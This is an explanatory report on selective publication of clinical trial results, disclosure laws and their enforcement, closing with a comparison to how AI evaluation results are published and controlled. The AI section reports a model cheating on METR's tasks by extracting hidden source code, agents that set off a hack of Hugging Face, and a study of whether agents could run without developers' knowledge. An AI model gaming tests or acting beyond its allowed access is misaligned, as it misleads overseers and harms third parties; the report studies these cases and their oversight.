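A company's money may matter less than its control over the work. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, reviewed eight studies covering 2,725 trials. Each study compared trials within the same meta-analyses, so the treatments were similar. Overall, commercially funded trials did not show clearly larger benefits than the others. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), where a figure below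 1 means that commercial trials exaggerated the benefit.

The result changed when Nejstgaard's team separated two kinds of study. Those that looked only at who paid found no exaggeration (ratio 1.06, interval 0.95 to 1.17). Those that looked at whether the funder was likely to have influenced the trial found an exaggeration of 12% (ratio 0.88, interval 0.79 to 0.97). If trials without such influence showed that a drug cut the odds of a heart attack by 20%, a ratio of 0.88 would mean that trials with it showed a cut of about 30%. The team had planned this comparison in advance, but they want others to confirm it because it conflicts with earlier findings.

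Perlis and colleagues found a similar pattern in 162 placebo-controlled psychiatric trials. Company funding alone was not clearly linked to whether the drug beat placebo (odds ratio 1.5, confidence interval 0.7 to 3.4). But trials with an author who had financial ties, such as consulting fees or a job with the sponsor, had 4.9 times the odds of a positive result (1.9 to 12.7). The ties may not have caused the results, because companies may seek out senior researchers as consultants, and those researchers may run better trials.

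Siena and colleagues studied a sample of highly cited trials. Of the trials funded only by companies, 92% favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those funded by companies and others. These rates are high partly because successful trials attract more citations.

### What academics control

Academic authors have only partial control over most company trials. Rasmussen and colleagues examined 200 such trials and found that the company took part in the data analysis in 146 and academics in 79. Academics did everything without the company or a contractor in only eight.

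The 80 academics who answered the team's survey described their own trials as follows.

| Lead academic's answer | Trials, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Academics had the final say on the design | 29 |
| Academics alone had the final say on the article | 52 |
| The lead academic had access to the entire dataset | 63 |
| The lead academic had signed an agreement with the company | 63 |
| The article left out part of the company's or a contractor's role | 17 |

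Academics were less independent than some of these answers suggest. Of the 52 trials in which academics supposedly had the final say on the article, 40 had company employees as co-authors. Eight academics said their contract let the company comment on the manuscript but not veto it, yet six of those eight articles also had company co-authors, who would normally have to approve the article. One academic was the last author on a paper, usually a senior position, but didn't know who had written the first draft.

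Articles can also overstate academics' access to the data. Rasmussen's team could compare the article with the lead academic's own account for 73 trials. In five of them, the article said that the academic had access, but the academic said otherwise.

Academics sometimes win arguments with sponsors. One described insisting on a placebo group, for safety reasons, against the company's wishes. Another wrote that the company responded to a disagreement by wanting to "postpone and change the wording". Commenting on the survey in *Shining a light on industry collaboration*, Rasmussen and Lundh (2018) say it is easy to see why academics accept limits on their freedom, since they gain large grants and articles in prominent journals. The survey may have missed some of the closest relationships, because a few of the lead academics had since taken full-time industry jobs and declined to take part.

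### Unreported trials at universities

Universities have a poor record of reporting their trials. *Publication and reporting of clinical trial results* (Chen et al., 2016) examined trials from leading American academic medical centres that ended between 2007 and 2010. By July 2014, 67% of the 4,347 trials had results in a journal or on ClinicalTrials.gov, but only 36% had reported them within two years, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025). The share reported within two years ranged from 16% at the worst centre to 55% at the best. Some of these trials may have had company funding, so the universities may not always have been free to publish.

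More recent figures from northern Europe are better, but many results are still missing. *Results reporting for clinical trials led by medical universities and university hospitals*, by Nilsonne, Wieschowski and colleagues, covers trials in five Nordic countries. Cochrane reports that 22% of those completed between 2016 and 2019 never had any results made public, and that these unreported trials involved 83,903 patients. Only about half of all the trials had results available within two years.

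*Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center* (2024) covers 93 trials sponsored by Rennes University Hospital in France. Investigators had reported the main results of 36 trials and only secondary analyses of another 18. The remaining 39 had enrolled 6,735 patients and cost about €5 million. The most common reason investigators gave for not reporting results was lack of time, cited by 42% of them, followed by practical difficulties such as delays in getting the results.

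Academic trials often have no one whose job is to get them published. Hoffmann, Grossmann and Widmann explain in *Academic clinical trials* (2022) that the sponsor and the investigator are often the same person. A drug company has publication planners and, if it wants to sell the drug, a commercial reason to publish the results. Companies also tend to comply better with laws that require sponsors to post results.

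But a low publication rate doesn't necessarily mean a biased record. Suppose a university and a company each run 100 trials, half of them positive. The university publishes 20 positive and 20 negative trials, while the company publishes 48 positive and 32 negative ones. The company has published twice as many trials, but 60% of them are positive. The university's published trials match the true positive rate of 50%, although readers never see the results of its other 60 trials.

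Academics find time more easily for exciting results, and researchers in the surveys described earlier often blamed negative findings or a lack of interest for not submitting their work. Bradley, DeVito and colleagues, in *Reducing bias and improving transparency in medical research*, argue that universities encourage selective reporting by rewarding researchers for publishing a lot and in prestigious journals.

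Loyalty to a treatment or a specialty can also affect how academics present a trial. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EXCEL, which compared stents with bypass surgery for narrowed heart arteries. The main outcome was similar in both groups, but more patients died after receiving stents. The manuscript played down this difference, and the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned while it was under submission. The trial's authors included stent specialists, but a stent manufacturer had also sponsored the trial, so it's unclear whether professional loyalty, commercial interest or both shaped the manuscript. Evidence on the effects of non-financial interests is generally limited, and researchers rarely disclose them. In one sample of 200 trials, 57% disclosed financial interests and 4% disclosed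 non-financial ones.

### Independence or compulsory disclosure

Company-sponsored trials are more likely to report favourable results and conclusions, but sponsorship doesn't show that a particular trial is wrong. It also doesn't predict whether a trial will go unreported, because universities fail to report so many of their own.

In an opinion article quoted by Medical Xpress (2018), Rasmussen's team call independent trials "the way forward" and urge academics to refuse to work with companies that demand control. Academics can work independently and still accept company money. In some of the company-funded trials the team surveyed, academics held the database, did their own analysis and were free to publish.

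Oostrom would rather keep company funding and require sponsors to publish all their results, according to Drug Discovery News. Companies pay for an estimated 70% of trials, and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so replacing their money would be very expensive. Oostrom also found that sponsorship made less difference after 2005, when leading journals began to require trial registration. Other rules and habits were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole change.

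Compulsory disclosure of results looks like the better first step. It deals with missing trials, which seem to be the largest known source of the sponsorship effect, and it applies to universities too. The Rennes investigators lacked time to write up their trials, and more independence would not have changed that. But disclosure can't make a company choose a fair comparison treatment, and busy doctors may still read only a favourable abstract. For trials likely to change how doctors treat patients, there is a good case for also having academics hold the data and do the analysis, even if a company pays.

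## Have trial registers and disclosure laws worked?

Registers and disclosure laws have made many more trial results public, but many sponsors still ignore them, and regulators rarely punish those that do. In the United States, results are missing for between a fifth and a third of the trials that the law probably covers. Even sponsors that comply fully can still choose the journal and decide what the article emphasises.

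The main measures differ in which choices they take from the sponsor.

| Measure | Choice it takes away | Choice it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' registration rule, 2005 | Keeping a trial secret until its result is known | Whether to report the result at all |
| US law on posting results, 2007 | Withholding the main results and side effects | Which journal to use and what the article puts first |
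| European release of study reports, 2015 | Keeping the full report confidential after applying for approval | How much to black out to protect patients' privacy |
| EU regulation on drug trials, applied since 2022 | Withholding the results, or a summary that the public can follow | Which journal to use and what the article puts first |
| Declaration of Helsinki, 2024 version | None by law | All of them, unless journals or ethics committees insist |
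| FDA release of rejection letters, since 2025 | Giving a flattering account of why the FDA rejected a drug | Whether to publish the trials in a journal |
| UK rules, since April 2026 | Leaving a drug trial unregistered or unreported | Which journal to use and what the article puts first |

### Registration before the first patient

Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required trials to be registered before the first patient joins if they are to be published in its member journals, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* A company doesn't know at that point how a trial will turn out, so it has to register every trial it might want to publish in one of those journals. If the trial fails, the entry stays in the register, and outsiders can see whether its results are missing.

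But the editors can only refuse to publish a paper, which doesn't deter a sponsor that has decided not to write one. Many researchers still register trials late or not at all. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached their main results between 2014 and 2017, and investigators had registered 64% of them in advance. In the random sample of trials published in 2024, described earlier, the figure was 53%.

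### The American law on posting results

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome. Sponsors must post how many patients started and finished, the primary and secondary outcomes with any appropriate statistical tests, and the adverse events (Gottfried, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, 2026). They must do so whether or not the drug is approved (Foley & Lardner, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026). This fills a gap in the FDA's published reviews, which mostly cover approved drugs.

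The law doesn't cover phase I trials or small feasibility studies of devices. It also sets no requirements for a trial's design, so a sponsor can still choose a weak comparison treatment. Sponsors can get more time to report results if they have applied for approval or expect to do so soon.

At first most sponsors ignored the law. *The TrialsTracker* (2016) put compliance at one in five. In September 2016 the government issued detailed rules, which took effect in 2017. According to Scientific American's *US Toughens Rules for Clinical-Trial Transparency*, the rules let the government enforce penalties. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that the duty to post results also covered trials from the previous decade.

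The best-known study of compliance under the new rules was published by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre in *The Lancet* in 2020. Of 4,209 trials that were due to report, 41% posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov within the year allowed, and 64% had posted them at all. Companies were more likely to comply than universities. The 41% figure matches an analysis in which 59% of trials missed the deadline, cited in *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an Undark article republished by The Good Men Project.

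The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 for each day that results are late. A year's delay on one trial could cost $3.65 million, about a tenth of the average cost of a late-stage trial. The FDA has never collected any of these fines, though an independent tracker that DeVito helps to run estimates that it could have collected more than $120 billion in total.

Fines come at the end of a slow procedure. The FDA first sends a warning, called a pre-notice, then reviews the trial again. If results are still missing, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and the sponsor has 30 days to respond before it risks a fine. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no penalties.

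Notices seem to work on the sponsors who get them. *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*, from TechTarget, describes two cases. Acceleron Pharma published the results of a cancer trial in a paywalled journal in 2019, but posted them in the register only after the FDA threatened a fine. Ocugen's eye drug failed on its primary outcomes in a phase III trial, and the company posted the results within the 30-day deadline. The Ocugen case is closer to what the law's supporters intended, because it made the results of a failed trial public.

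The FDA (2024) answered a petition in which the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked for tougher enforcement. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to make pre-notices public but refused to start imposing fines, citing its discretion.

### The reminders of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not passed the register's quality checks. The FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results posted.

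That percentage is an estimate, because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), by TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, explains that FDA staff have to go through each trial's files to be sure. For its mass mailing, the FDA skipped that review, searched the register for likely offenders and sent automated emails. TranspariMED also cites an independent tracker that puts the missing share at 21.5%.

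Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, both lawyers in the field, think deliberate concealment is rare. In their experience, sponsors miss deadlines, lose staff or never settle who is responsible for posting results, and sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. Two other lawyers said in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that many sponsors think about the journal article and don't know they must also post results separately.

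Lawyers who advise sponsors have a reason to see missing results as innocent mistakes, but the FDA's own numbers partly support that view. They work out to an average of about 1.4 trials per recipient, which would probably be higher if a few large companies were hiding failed trials in bulk. The missing results seem to be spread thinly across many sponsors, some of which may run trials only occasionally. But a small company with one failed drug can still have a strong motive to hide it, and the average doesn't show what the missing trials found.

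People who want more disclosure disagree about whether reminders are enough. DeVito told Undark that the FDA did not need to threaten lawsuits, since notifying sponsors might scare enough of them into reporting. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the agency to "just drop the hammer" and impose fines. Reminders are a sensible start if most offenders are disorganised or unaware of the law. But they will do least for the trials that matter most, because a company that has deliberately withheld a bad result already knows that it is missing.

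By early November 2026 the FDA still hadn't fined anyone, though in October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The agency hasn't said whether it will repeat the mass mailing. TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients under freedom of information law, check which have since posted results, and name those that haven't.

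### Companies and universities

Large companies post trial results more reliably than universities do. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, reports this in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* and attributes it to big companies' regulatory departments. Other countries' figures show the same gap.

| Sponsors | Trials | Share with results in a register |
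|---|---|---|
| Private sector, France | Completed in 2021 | 69% within three years |
| Public sector, France | Completed in 2021 | 21% within three years |
| Seven California universities | Main results due 2014–2017 | 46% |
| Thirty UK universities | Overdue by October 2020 | About 10% (US register only) |

The French figures come from *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?*, a 2026 editorial in the independent drug bulletin *Prescrire*. The British ones come from *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, which found 1,468 trials without posted results. American law clearly required results for only four of these, although the 2020 court ruling probably raises that number. In most cases, the universities were failing to follow the World Health Organization's recommendations, which nobody can enforce.

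Academics also make more results public than the registers show. The California investigators had published articles on 69% of their trials, while 46% had results in the register. Counting articles, register entries, abstracts and posters, the investigators had reported something from 58% of the trials within two years and 81% within five.

Sponsors are better at reporting results when a regulator has asked for a particular study. The FDA often requires further studies when it approves a drug. According to RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, sponsors completed these studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs, and most of the results appeared on ClinicalTrials.gov or in another publication. The FDA knows which studies it has asked for, whereas under the 2007 law it must first work out which trials the law covers.

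### Europe, Britain and the Declaration of Helsinki

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors of phase II to IV drug trials to post a scientific summary and a summary for laypeople in a single European database. They must do so within 12 months of the trial's end, or six months if the patients were children, as Health Action International (2026) set out in a letter to the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

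TranspariMED's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes the first study of compliance, from 2026. Some of the trials that broke the law had still reported their results to doctors. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the failures the researchers counted. Some sponsors had posted no scientific summary, or one that gave no data for the primary outcome or had the data blacked out. Others had posted the scientific summary and left out only the version for laypeople, which breaks the law but doesn't hide the result from doctors.

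National authorities can fine sponsors under the regulation but rarely do, according to Prescrire. After Health Action International and other groups complained in June 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national regulators acknowledged in their *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) that posting results is a legal requirement. The EMA now emails sponsors when results fall due and shows each national regulator which of its trials are late. It has also promised to publish figures on posted results by the end of the year (TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results*).

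The UK's rules came into force on 28 April 2026. Sponsors must list their drug trials in a public register, publish a summary of the results there, and offer participants a plain-language summary. An entry in the EU's database doesn't count. Sense about Science's *The AllTrials Campaign* lists the possible penalties as fines, imprisonment and refusal of permission for future trials. Refusing permission may prove the most useful, because a regulator can do it without going to court and it hurts universities and companies that want to keep running trials. It would do little to a company that has given up on its only drug. It is too early to know whether sponsors obey the rules.

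Sense about Science, Ben Goldacre, the *BMJ* and others founded AllTrials in 2013 to press for the registration and reporting of every trial, including past ones. By 2016, 89,000 people and 700 organisations supported the campaign. The October 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for research on people, makes publishing results an ethical duty, including negative and inconclusive ones, and states that journals should not accept research that breaks its principles. AllTrials calls the revision groundbreaking, but the 2013 version already said much the same about negative results, and the Declaration carries no penalties. Journals and ethics committees can cite it if they want to refuse a sponsor.

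### Study reports and rejection letters

A register entry is a few tables, while a clinical study report can run to thousands of pages. In one sample of 78, the reports had up to 8,805 times as many pages as their journal articles. The EMA has released documents on request since 2010. Under Policy 0070, which took effect in January 2015, it also publishes the study reports that companies submit when they apply for EU-wide approval.

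In *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, Ferran and Nevitt (2019) reviewed what researchers had learned from clinical study reports. The reports are more complete than journal articles, as IQWiG's comparison showed, and are especially useful for studying harms because many include narratives of what happened to individual patients. In trials of duloxetine for incontinence, five patients on the drug had eight adverse events that appeared only in the narratives. One patient's "nervous breakdown" was coded as "mental disorder".

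Readers of the published reports usually can't see these narratives. Sponsors have to anonymise a report before the EMA publishes it. The EMA advises them to disguise the narratives instead of removing them, but by November 2017 most published reports had them fully blacked out. Privacy is a real concern, since a rare disease and a few dates might identify someone, but blacking out every narrative also hides the best evidence on side effects.

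Few reviewers use the reports anyway. In a 2016 survey of people who had worked on Cochrane reviews, only 10% of the 156 respondents had used or asked for regulatory data, and 85% had never considered it. The survey went to more than 7,000 people, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

Study reports also let outsiders publish a trial. In 2013 Doshi and other researchers launched Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT), an initiative that asks sponsors to publish their trials or correct misleading reports of them. If a sponsor doesn't, independent researchers can write up the trial from the original documents. The best-known result is the reanalysis of Study 329. But that team also needed the company's patient data and the forms doctors had filled in during the trial, which most researchers will struggle to get.

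The FDA began publishing its rejection letters in July 2025, starting with more than 200. The letters explain why the agency turned down an application, with some passages blacked out to protect trade secrets. If a drug is never approved, its letter may be the only place the public can read what FDA reviewers thought of the trials.

Investors seem to have gained the most so far. In BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*, an analyst said that companies can't easily misstate the reasons for a rejection when the FDA's rejection letter would contradict them. Other analysts have noticed companies becoming more open about FDA decisions in their own announcements. These are only the analysts' impressions. The letters also cover only the problems that led to the rejection, so they can't replace trial results.

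### What posting does to journal shopping

Posted results make journal shopping less rewarding. Suppose the invented knee tablet fails on pain but improves sleep, and two journals turn down an article that leads with sleep. Without a register, the company could keep submitting the article until a third journal accepted it, and readers could not find out about the pain result. If the company has posted its results, any reviewer or reader can look up the planned primary outcome and see that the tablet failed on it.

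Trial results should usually be public before the paper appears. The law allows a year to disclose them, whereas Pfizer's papers took a median of 28 months to appear even when the first journal accepted them. A company can no longer keep a result secret while it spends another year looking for a lenient journal, unless it breaks the law or qualifies for a delay.

But a register reveals a changed outcome only if someone compares it with the published article. Doctors mostly read articles, and a register's tables don't explain what the numbers mean for patients. Reviewers and editors could make the comparison for them, but COMPare found undeclared changes to outcomes in most of the trials it checked at five leading journals. The knee company could therefore post an accurate table and still publish the article about sleep in a journal, for its sales staff to hand to doctors. Registers also don't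 record where a sponsor submitted its manuscript or what the reviewers objected to, so journal shopping stays hidden.

### Did the rules cause the improvement?

Reporting has clearly improved since the time when one sponsor in five complied with the American law. The FDA estimates that about 70% of covered trials now have results, and the independent tracker's estimate is nearly 79%. These figures aren't exactly comparable, because some studies count only results posted on time while others include late ones, and they use different methods to determine which trials the law covers. But Jennifer Miller of Yale, who rates drug companies on their openness, told Undark that her work suggests transparency might be getting worse.

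It is harder to say how much of the improvement the rules caused. A study Tidmarsh co-authored found that reporting improved after the 2017 rules, particularly among trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research. But at about the same time, the NIH had introduced its own reporting policy for the trials it funded. Sponsors may have responded to the law, to the NIH, or to campaigners who had started to publish league tables. Any of these could also explain the more open reporting of newer antidepressant trials.

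Europe offers a slightly better comparison. A few years ago the EMA began sending reminder emails about missing results, although it had no power to enforce reporting. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* says that reporting rose substantially, even for very old trials, and rose most in countries where the national regulator also prompted sponsors. RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* describes six national regulators that were prompting sponsors and four that seemed to be doing little or nothing.

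Reporting rose most in countries where sponsors received more reminders, which suggests that the reminders had some effect. But the countries weren't chosen at random, and regulators that send more reminders may work in countries where universities were already under pressure to report. The article was also written to persuade the FDA to do the same.

In March 2026 the FDA emailed reminders to all 2,200 sponsors at once. In its follow-up, TranspariMED can count the results posted since, but it can't tell how many sponsors would have posted them anyway. If the FDA had emailed a random half first and the rest six months later, comparing the two groups would have shown how many results the reminders brought in.

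## Are AI evaluation results published selectively too?

AI evaluation results are published selectively at least sometimes. Developers have tested many versions of an AI model in private and published only the best version's score, and some have had the right to approve what outside testers wrote about their models. Nobody knows how often unfavourable results go unpublished, because nobody has a full list of the tests.

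### Who tests AI models

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or what harm it might help someone cause. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which the model is scored. In other kinds, specialists try to make the model misbehave, or measure how much it helps people with a dangerous task.

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run many tests themselves and publish results in a system card, a report released with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers coding benchmarks, the risk that the model could help someone make weapons, and how the company decided to release it. Developers also publish results in company posts and in preprints, papers put online before peer review.

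Outside organisations test AI models. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. Governments have testing bodies too, including the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Public leaderboards rank models, often by ordinary users' votes.

An outside evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Developers may also give evaluators resources. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that developers gave METR computing credits in its early years, though METR has since raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months (METR's *Updates*).

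Readers don't always know who paid for a test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written for the research group Epoch AI, and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a high score on the benchmark. The delay hid a conflict of interest from readers, but it isn't evidence that the score was wrong.

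Most of the choices that drug companies make about their results have a rough counterpart in AI.

| Choice in medicine | Counterpart in AI evaluation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving failed trials unpublished | Keeping weaker versions' scores private | Direct evidence from one leaderboard |
| Switching or dropping outcomes | Choosing a test's format or leaving out a comparison | Clear gaps in reports, unclear motives |
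| Approving the journal article | Approving the evaluator's report | Terms described by evaluators and reporters |
| Journal shopping | Choosing a lenient evaluator | A recognised risk, but no clear public case |
| Keeping regulators' files closed | Keeping government tests secret | Official refusals in 2026 |

### Private versions on a public leaderboard

The best evidence of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

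*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had entered many unreleased versions under false names and were free to publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and another 16 on a leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

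Picking the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on which users happen to vote and what they ask. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, the chance that at least one scores above their true level is 99.9% (1 − 0.5¹⁰). If the scores are normally distributed, the best one will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above that level.

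Singh's team reported margins of error of about 20 points either way for one small model, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that much noise, the average inflation would be as follows.

| Equally good versions tested | Best score above the true level, in standard deviations | In leaderboard points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
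| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A difference of fifteen points can move a model several places. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. As a test, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between.

LMArena, the site's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose between the two scores will publish the higher one, even if it is higher only by chance.

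LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh's team simulated private testing and reported gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures are hard to reconcile, and LMArena pointed out that they depend on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is smaller than the 22 points in the table mainly because more votes reduce noise.

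LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it didn't dispute that the scores of unreleased versions stayed private, and said it had always published results only for models the public could use.

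Some of the gain from private testing is real, since a developer that tries ten different versions may find a better one. Suppose the versions' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Combined with measurement error, this gives the measured scores a standard deviation of about 14 points (√(10² + 10²)), and the best of ten is on average about 22 points above the mean. About 11 of those points are a real improvement, and the rest are luck.

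New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck. If the site pools all votes, a model that gained 15 lucky points from 1,000 private votes would keep about half of them after 1,000 new votes, and only 1.5 points after 9,000. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, the site marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. A developer that offers a model on the site before its general release must also confirm in writing that the released version is identical.

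The new rule should remove most of the inflation from luck, but developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any they don't like. Readers can't find out how many versions a developer tried. New votes also won't correct the score of a model tuned to please the site's users. No one outside Meta and the site knows how much Meta gained in 2025, because Singh's team could count the private versions but couldn't see their final scores.

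### Gaps in safety reports

The evidence on system cards is mostly about missing information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist for describing tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion.

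Some of the omissions affected what readers could conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving virology laboratory problems, using a version in which the model had to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later ran the harder version, in which a model has to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill.

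Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed's team added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

Both gaps made a model look less dangerous, but that doesn't prove the developers intended it. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report. Reed's team also chose these examples to show how much a missing detail can matter, so the examples don't show whether omissions usually favour the developer. Like IQWiG's comparison of journal articles and study reports, the checklist measures completeness rather than bias.

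The three reports were among the most detailed available. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in a standard form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model. They found capability scores but no safety results or outside risk assessment.

Developers sometimes describe a test without giving the result. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Anthropic's system card did this several times, while accepting that the company had its reasons. Other results are public but hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For most of the tests that weren't benchmarks, the developers gave too little information for readers to tell what a given result meant.

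Like drug companies, AI developers and evaluators can choose between several ways of analysing the same test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

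| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR published all three figures and warned that none was a robust measurement. A developer that published only one could have made the model look ordinary or far ahead of its rivals without reporting anything false.

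### Who approves an outside evaluator's report

METR had to submit its report on GPT-5.6 Sol to OpenAI's communications and legal teams for approval. METR said both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that the review did not change any of the report's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

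Four months earlier, METR had begun a pilot on better terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. The companies supplied their strongest internal models and a wide range of private information. They could not veto the public report, but they could remove private information about themselves. METR mentioned those removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the pilot without METR telling the public.

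METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but METR acknowledged that its working relationships had influenced such judgements.

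The same pressure affected an investigation later in 2026, after autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI removed private information from their report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings and said the company had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they said they were influenced, in both writing and editing the report, by the fear of discouraging developers from inviting investigators.

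In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon expressed a similar view. According to two of Reuters' anonymous sources, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies were worried about evaluators passing trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

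Ten days later Anthropic announced three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | What Anthropic controls |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Whether the evaluator may publish |
| Second | More information | Removal of confidential details |
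| Third, so far METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Removal of narrowly defined details |

Evaluators at the second and third levels can publicly dispute a removal but can't reveal what was removed. METR had much weaker rights in its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, when its confidentiality agreements gave it no right to disclose what it found. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, which puts it closer to the position of many academics who work on company drug trials.

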